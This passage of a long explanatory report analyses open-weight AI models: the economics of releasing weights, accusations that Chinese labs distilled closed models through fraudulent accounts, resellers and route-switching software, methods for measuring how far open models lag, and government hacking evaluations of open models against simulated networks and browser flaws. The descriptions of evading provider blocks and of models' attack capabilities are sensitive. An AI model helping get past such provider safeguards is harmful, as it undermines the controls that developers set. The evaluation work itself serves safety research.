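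### Why companies give weights away

A company can benefit from giving a model away if it gains more elsewhere than it loses in sales. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it had few model sales to lose when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg wrote at the time that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Meta also got free research from scientists in many countries who worked on Llama. It has since become less open with its models, and its strongest model in July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed. In results from Amazon (2026), Muse Spark Open, a version that Meta does publish, scored 57% on the programming test DeepSWE, compared with 78% for K3.1 Pro.

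Chinese companies had a more practical reason to publish weights. Lambert, who has visited several of them, thinks most want to build the best possible model, much as OpenAI does, and released weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. They are also short of chips, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3 in July because of demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. A company whose chips are fully occupied loses little when another host serves customers it would have turned away.

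OpenAI sells access to its models, so giving away its best one would be very costly. It released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. Anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it, while businesses that must keep data on their own machines got a model they could use. OpenAI was also under pressure from R1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said days after R1's release that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

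Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model Amazon has built in-house (Slashdot, 2026, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*). Amazon says customers wanted an open-weight model from an American company (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Amazon also rents out computers, so it can profit from a free model. Customers can download Ergo or run it on Amazon's cloud, where the standard service produces over 400 tokens a second and a preview version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Nvidia has a similar motive. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes Nvidia's open models as a bet that they will increase demand for its chips.

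### What would make them stop?

Lack of money could stop the smaller companies from releasing open weights. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties as soon as late 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. Success could also stop them, because a company with enough chips and plenty of paying customers loses more when it lets other hosts sell its model. Alibaba used to keep its largest models for its own cloud service, though in July 2026 it promised to publish one with 2.4 trillion weights.

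Governments could also intervene. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, which Lambert takes as a sign that Beijing doesn't yet see serious danger in current models. Lambert expects Beijing to intervene if that changes. The earlier estimate of an 88% chance that at least one of twenty developers releases a model assumed that each decides independently, which isn't true of Chinese developers if one government can stop them all. If there is a 20% chance that Beijing halts releases, the chance of a Chinese release can't exceed 80%, however many capable companies China has. A single American developer with an even chance of releasing an equally good model could raise the total to 90%. So Ergo makes the supply of open models more secure even though K3.1 Pro beats it on most of the public tests Amazon reports.

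Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that free models hold back the frontier, and Lambert agrees that they reduce closed companies' profits, leaving less money for the next model. Lambert still considers this good for society because it spreads AI's benefits and leaves a few companies with less power. But if open developers rely on closed companies for major discoveries, reducing those companies' profits could eventually slow open developers' progress too.

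### How distillation works

In the original technical method, which dates from 2015, a student model learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Training reduces

error = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "rises" 70%, "falls" 20% and other words 10%, the student learns all of those proportions. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word it picked, say "rises". The student can then learn only from

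error = −log q("rises")

which is the ordinary training method applied to text that another model wrote. Lambert therefore prefers to call it synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

A developer first collects questions, which is often the hardest part, then sends them to the teacher model, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and accused DeepSeek of extracting it anyway. Google also began hiding Gemini's reasoning, probably to prevent such extraction.

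After fine-tuning on these answers, the student goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts, so the developer has to pay for the computing. A closed model can score the attempts, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude this way, but Lambert doubts that anyone could afford to use the most expensive models as graders at a large scale.

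Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become normal in industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use from one expensive query.

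The practice is legal and common, and American and Chinese developers learn from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American products that run on Chinese open models. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot would break Anthropic's terms by doing the same with Claude, because customers need permission to train competing models on its outputs. OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions.

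### The accusation of September 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a broader accusation in an April memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memo, alleged in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

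On September 8, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described resellers called "transfer stations" that disguise where requests come from, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. They concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' work.

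Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek published the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The newer American models might have contributed to later updates of V3 and R1, but not to the original releases that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI gives it away under a licence that permits this. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which closed model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic had already reported some of the campaigns from its own records.

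China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its commerce ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and threatened retaliation (China Economic Review, 2026, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*). Chinese officials had been milder in private at a July meeting in Chengdu, where they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

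An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed that and called distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much of the catching up does it explain?

The agencies' argument depends on scale, and Anthropic's February figures allow a rough check. The table multiplies the number of exchanges by two alternative estimates of tokens per exchange, a low guess of 1,000 and Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000.

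| Company | Exchanges with Claude | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 to 325 billion |

For comparison, the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable. DeepSeek's use of Claude was therefore tiny, while Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected enough to make a difference to fine-tuning. The figures for these three companies cover only one American provider and only the accounts it had caught by February.

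Companies put effort into getting this text, so they must have found it useful, but they may not have depended on it. At $15 per million tokens, a usual price for output from Anthropic's mid-sized models, even 400 billion tokens would cost about $6 million. A company training models with trillions of weights can easily afford that, and it would be worth paying to save a few weeks.

Lambert mainly argues that distillation helps most at a stage of training that now matters less. Before developers used much reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers accounted for a larger share of a model's final ability. Now it provides a starting point, and a great deal of expensive training follows. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably appeared too late to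 influence K3. The agencies disagree, stating that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) supports Lambert's general view, describing text from frontier models as a very good way to start teaching a model to reason but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

Lambert, who advocates open models, has given distillation more credit at other times. In February 2026, he wrote that constant distillation was probably behind "a large portion" of open models' ability to keep up, though he already expected reinforcement learning to reduce its importance. He also thinks distillation is very useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead. So distillation could help a model catch up in a new skill much more than it improves the model overall.

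K3.1 Pro offers a partial test of whether Moonshot needed a steady supply of Claude's answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro later that month, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot should have struggled to reach that score if it had needed such a supply.

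But the test is weak because K3.1 Pro came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had introduced the defences over the preceding months, and Moonshot could have been using text it collected earlier. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, which Moonshot finished by July. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late November, Moonshot was reportedly distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

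The two insiders' view fits this evidence better than Washington's. Moonshot has published designs that improve efficiency, which a developer that could only copy would not have done. Distillation probably saves these companies some time, especially in new skills, but there is little reason to think it accounts for most of their progress.

### What evidence would settle it?

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published accusations don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Counting stolen tokens can't do that. Researchers would need to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with a closed model's answers and once without, and compare the results. Then

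months saved = (score with distillation − score without) ÷ points the frontier gains per month

As a hypothetical example, if a model scored 50 with distillation and 47 without it, and the frontier gained 1.5 points a month, distillation would have saved two months. Chinese developers may already have run such comparisons privately, since they need to know which data is worth collecting. Comparing their training records with the American providers' logs would also show whether K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers.

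Outsiders will have to judge how much Chinese developers depend on closed models by what happens as access to those models gets harder. A slowdown at Moonshot alone would be weak evidence of dependence, because Washington is tightening limits on chip sales at the same time. Le Fil IA's *Après le blocage d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic, un développeur chinois d'IA se tourne* (2026), an automated summary of the Reuters report, attributes the likely delay of Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K4, to a lack of foreign computing power.

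A comparison among Chinese companies would be more informative, since the chip limits affect all of them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot most, because big technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. If distillation is as important as the American agencies believe, the independents should fall behind those companies once their stored answers go out of date. If they keep pace, Lambert is probably right. The comparison would miss anything the independents learn from open models that somebody else had distilled. It will also have to wait for models trained mostly after the new defences. Le Fil IA's summary puts Z.AI's GLM-5.5 in early 2027 and Kimi K4 in the middle of that year.

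## How far behind are open-weight models now, and how is the lag measured?

If the new defences against distillation slow Chinese developers down, their models should fall further behind the best closed ones. Checking this requires measuring the lag, and recent estimates range from about two months to ten. The researchers mostly studied the same models, but they asked different questions and used different tests.

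### The lag at a fixed score

The usual method is to pick a score and compare two dates:

lag = date an open-weight model reached the score − date a closed model first reached it

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on about September 1, 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model. If nobody does so by the end of January 2027, the lag will be 152 days.

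The lag on the day of release is therefore the shortest it will ever be for that model. Someone who averages over every day gets a larger number:

average lag = lag at release + half the wait for the next record-setting open-weight model

With a lag of 64 days at release and a new record every 100 days, the average is 114 days.

The lag depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from October 23. Counting from then, the lag was only 52 days. For misuse, the later date, when Moonshot published the weights, is the right one, because Moonshot could supervise every user until then.

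The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind. It scores 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo came out. The longer lag matters to a government agency that won't use Chinese models, but criminals have no reason to avoid them.

People also describe the gap in points, which can change much faster. When Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis expected the release of the model's weights to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on its other scale, the Intelligence Index. By December 4 the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), because closed developers had by then released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

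Scores on the Intelligence Index are also hard to compare over time, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 at 54 in April, while the much stronger K3.1 Pro scored only 55 in October. Artificial Analysis built the Progress Index so that people can compare models released years apart.

Even two scales from the same company can give different results for the same model. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. By that measure, K3.1 Pro's lag at release would be five to nine weeks, depending on when in September Opus 5.5 came out.

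### Looking back and looking ahead

Raschka's 93 days is the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model now equals. Defenders would rather know when open-weight models will equal today's best closed model. Fable 5.2's score of 368 on December 3 was 31 points above K3.1 Pro's, and nobody can yet say how long that lead will last.

A rough forecast is possible from Epoch AI's index. In late April 2026 the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The open record had risen from 133.1 to 151.6 in the 16 months since DeepSeek-V3, or about 1.16 points a month. At that speed, open-weight models would need

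(159.4 − 151.6) ÷ 1.16 ≈ 6.7 months

to match GPT-5.5 Pro. The forecast fails if open developers speed up, run out of money or stop releasing weights.

The average time open-weight models have taken to match closed models can understate the current lag, because it leaves out closed models they haven't matched yet. If open-weight models matched five closed models after four months each, but have spent a year failing to match a sixth, the average is still four months. Recent closed models are the most likely to be left out.

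### The main estimates

| Estimate | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch AI's index | Average over score levels since January 2023; statistical ties count as matches | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch AI's index | Average over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026; ties count | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | Lag on the day each record-setting open-weight model came out | About 2 to 3.5 months for recent models |
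| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, mid-2026 | 9 public, 8 private | Time from a closed model passing a score to an open-weight model passing it | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Lag on the day the weights came out | About 2 to 6 months for several flagship models |

Epoch AI's index and the Progress Index both use item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that educational testers developed this method to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, uses a very simple version:

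score = slope × (capability − difficulty), but never below 0% or above 100%

A computer finds the model capabilities, test difficulties and test slopes that best fit all the known scores. If a test has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 5 percentage points per point of capability, a model with a capability of 125 scores 25%, and one with 135 scores 75%. Models with capabilities of 145 and 160 both score 100%, so this test would show no lag between them even if they came out a year apart. Harder tests can separate them, and the index puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

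Capability scores are estimates, so two models with slightly different scores may be equally capable. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI accounted for this by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much this rule can matter. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days before K2.6. If the rule also counted K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2, which scored about two points more, the lag would be only 74 days, measured from February 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI released the next better models. A 5% chance of being better is a generous standard for catching up, and the six-month figure seems fairer to compare with estimates that use plain scores.

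Epoch AI's other measurement also suggests a lag of more than four months. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used plain scores and still found shorter lags. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had beaten every earlier one on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind when it came out, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4. These are lags on the day of release, which explains part of the difference. But V4 Pro came out just four days after K2.6, which was five months behind on Epoch AI's index by the same method. The rest of the difference must come mainly from which tests each index includes.

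### Was Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, or 16 months?

Two different figures for how far Llama 3.1 405B lagged at its release in July 2024 are both correct. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, and it is also the usual example of open-weight models taking 16 months to catch up with GPT-4.

| Question | Closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| How long after GPT-4 did Llama come out and beat it? | GPT-4, March 2023 | 16 months |
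| How old was the first closed model to score at least as high as Llama? | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 71 days |
| Was the best closed model clearly better than Llama? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No lag |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, whose October 2025 study rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama scored 128.1, GPT-4o 128.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0. If Llama had scored half a point more, a strict comparison would have measured the lag from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, giving 33 days. A difference too small to be meaningful can therefore double or halve the lag for a single model.

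Raschka's series starts in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out, which raises the suspicion that an older closed model had already matched Llama and the series simply left it out. Epoch AI's data go back further and point the other way. The best earlier closed model with a score there, Claude 3 Opus, has 126.8, which is below Llama. (GPT-4 Turbo has no score in that dataset.)

Scores on the Intelligence Index suggest the opposite. On yaroslavvb's figures, Claude 3 Opus was at least as good as DeepSeek-V3, which had to beat Llama to count as a record. Llama's lag would then be at least 141 days. However, yaroslavvb warns that the oldest models score so low on this index that their order is unreliable. The start date may therefore have made the 71-day lag too short, but the evidence is split. The main reason the lag is 71 days rather than 16 months is that Llama was much better than GPT-4, so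 a backward-looking comparison would match it with a newer model regardless of the start date.

Epoch AI's newer data also strengthen the case that open-weight models reached GPT-4's level in July 2024. In these data, the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, with a wide margin of error, and the June version scores 121.8. Qwen2-72B, at 125.5 in the older data, beat the June version but fell just short of the original. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, beat both.

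### Public and private tests

The longest estimates come from the comparison of 17 benchmarks. For each test, it uses a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. This produced about 110 measurements.

This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's because a strong new open-weight model often passes several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lower ones most of a year earlier. For example, Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month measurement on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, though the model as a whole was not ten months behind. The table therefore does not show that private tests alone raised the lag from Raschka's two or three months to eight or ten.

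The contrast between public and private tests is more trustworthy because both results came from the same method. Open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This difference could have several causes.

Epoch AI suspects that open developers of all sizes tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to how easy it is to prepare models for public tests.

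Hosting faults can make open-weight models appear further behind than they are. Evaluators with secret test questions don't want to send them to a developer who might keep them, so they often run open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes set a model up badly. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier gained a little over one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a fault that lowered an open-weight model's score by two points would add nearly two months to its measured lag. A skilled attacker who ran the model properly would avoid the fault.

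Only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester run every model under comparable conditions. Developers reported many of the other scores themselves, especially in 2023 and 2024. A flattering score shortens the measured lag if the model is open and lengthens it if the model is closed.

Some of the private tests were partly exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's organisers sent questions to closed models through the companies' services. If this exposure helped the closed models, the lag measured on private tests is too long.

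Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at such a run.

Private and public tests also measure different skills. All three reasoning tests in the comparison were private, so open-weight models might do worse on them because they test reasoning rather than because they are private. The lags on other specialised tests fall in between. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and a similar lag in hacking.

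Training to the test still looks like the biggest single cause of the difference between the public and private figures, because open and closed developers both have strong reasons to do well on public benchmarks, but closed developers get far more feedback from paying customers. An attacker's task is rarely in a benchmark, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag on unfamiliar work. Defenders should still prepare for the shorter lag, because being ready four months early is a much smaller problem than being four months late.

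### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public or somebody publishes its scores, but its developer may have had it for months before that, as OpenAI had GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Anthropic finished training the model behind Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days before its release. If so, Ergo was 175 days behind the model's release and 289 days behind the end of its training.

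Epoch AI says its own estimates of the lag may be too short because closed developers hold finished models for a while before releasing them. Open developers do this too, which partly offsets the effect. The extra time helps only those who know about the model. Anthropic and the partners it lets in can use a private model to test and patch, but a hospital that has never heard of the model gets no extra time to prepare.

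### Is the lag shrinking?

Two of the studies suggest that the lag is shrinking. On yaroslavvb's chart, it falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting with a big advance by a closed model, and conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

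The halving of the catch-up time is based on very few numbers. In the second era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third, they took 4.8 months if the starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, but 6 months if it is GPT-5.2, which came out around the same time and scored higher. The starting point for the first era is unclear. A real decline is plausible, but three eras are too few to show that the time will halve again.

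By contrast, the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The two charts differ mainly in the baseline lag for early 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the model furthest behind on yaroslavvb's chart, came out less than four weeks before R1. V3 was an ordinary language model at a time when closed developers had moved on to reasoning models, and R1 was the first strong open-weight competitor to those models. The trend therefore shows a dramatic improvement if it starts at V3 but not if it starts at R1.

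Even R1's lag depends on the measure. Raschka puts it at 130 days, the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Cloutier and colleagues rated R1 about 12 points below OpenAI's model, and they say DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

Epoch AI's two average lags, three months and then four, are not clear evidence that the lag grew. The first estimate, from October, had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four, and Epoch AI then switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The lags for Raschka's flagship releases also show no clear direction: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

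Open-weight models seem to match landmark closed models sooner than they used to. They took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4, four to eight and a half months to match o1-preview, and about five months to match Opus 4.5. Since early 2025, though, the lag on public tests has mostly varied between two and six months, with no reliable trend. The lag on private tests is growing, which is a reason to doubt that open developers are about to catch up.

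### When the scale decides the answer

Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a test of single steps, they score less than one percentage point apart, so the weaker model seems to have nearly caught up. But it has an even chance of completing a 69-step job, while the stronger model has the same chance of completing a 693-step job. Measured by job length, the weaker model looks ten times worse.

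Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when this happens. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with one on a fixed budget that gains only from better chips and methods. If P is a measure of performance, C the compute each starts with, and b and a the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower, the gap after t years is

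P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC), where b > a > 1

If P has an upper limit, such as 100%, both developers approach it and the gap eventually shrinks to zero. Fogelson and colleagues call such a measure "meek". If P is the logarithm of compute, the gap is t × log(b ÷ a), which grows forever, and they call the measure "mighty". A measure without a limit can still be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10²⁶, a million times as many, raises that double logarithm (in base 10) only from 1.30 to 1.41.

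Fogelson and colleagues show the effect with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. They assume that the leader and the follower both start level with GPT-4, and that effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year for the leader and 3.8-fold for the follower. The table uses their formulas.

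| Year | Time horizon: leader | Time horizon: follower | Success on a four-hour task: leader | Success on a four-hour task: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 2035 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

The leader's advantage in time horizon keeps growing. Its advantage on a four-hour task rises to 43 points and then almost disappears. The two models are the same in both cases. (The dates come out too late because the formulas use an older estimate, in which time horizons double every seven months.)

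*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about real models by comparing Epoch AI's index, which rises in a fairly straight line, with METR's time horizons, which curve sharply upwards. If time horizon were the true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

Measuring the lag in months largely avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing a scale changes the number of points between two models but not the date when either passed a given level. In the example, the follower of 2031 is 3.6 years behind on both measures. However, a test's ceiling can distort even a lag measured in months. Once both models score close to 100%, random error hides the difference between them, so a tester records a tie and the measured lag falls to zero. This is another reason to distrust a short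 lag on an old, easy test.

The example also isn't a forecast for open-weight models, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon can all raise their budgets.

Which scale matters depends on what people want to do with the model. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program helps only those who play against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues think that some kinds of misuse, such as automated phishing, are like playing chess against humans. An attacker trying to get past defenders who use a stronger closed model is more like someone playing against another program, and a lead of a few months can still decide who wins.

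## How soon do dangerous abilities reach open-weight models, and what do they add?

The average lag across mathematics, programming and general knowledge may be a poor guide to how soon a particular dangerous ability will spread. Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to measure, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and check how far it gets. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so the evidence there is thinner and harder to interpret.

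### Short hacking tasks and a long attack

AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight called for an expert with more than ten years of it. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

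The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the hacking frontier even when it was new. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on GLM-5.2's results on the two tests. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

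GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.5 was smaller than V4-Pro's. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half as much as with Opus 4.5. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 1/45 of Opus 4.5's $12.50.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February, and equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking, compared with six months overall.

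GLM-5.2 was still a long way behind the best closed models of the time. CAISI ran it on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which models try to build working attacks (exploits) from 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, those two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

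### Why long attacks may lag further

Results for Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, help explain why a model can be close to the frontier on short tasks and further behind on long ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

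If every step were equally hard, the chance of getting a single step right would be

chance per step = (share of attacks completed)^(1/32)

If every step were equally hard, one success in ten attempts would mean a success rate of about 93% per step, and six or seven in ten would mean between 98% and 99%, so a gap of about six percentage points per step would account for the difference. But K3 would then have reached about step 12 on average, and it reached step 17, so the later steps are probably harder.

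AISI doesn't know why models stall. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked the skill for one particular step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. The reason matters for estimating the danger. If the model lacked only one skill, a criminal with some expertise could do that step by hand and let the model continue, so testing the model alone would understate what the two could do together. That help wouldn't be enough if the model couldn't sustain a long plan.

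The longer lag on network attacks might also be partly due to chance. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence.

K3 had another weakness that isn't reflected in the average number of steps. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison, but it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 could sometimes get through a weakly defended network, but it couldn't turn a browser flaw into full control of a machine.

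### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

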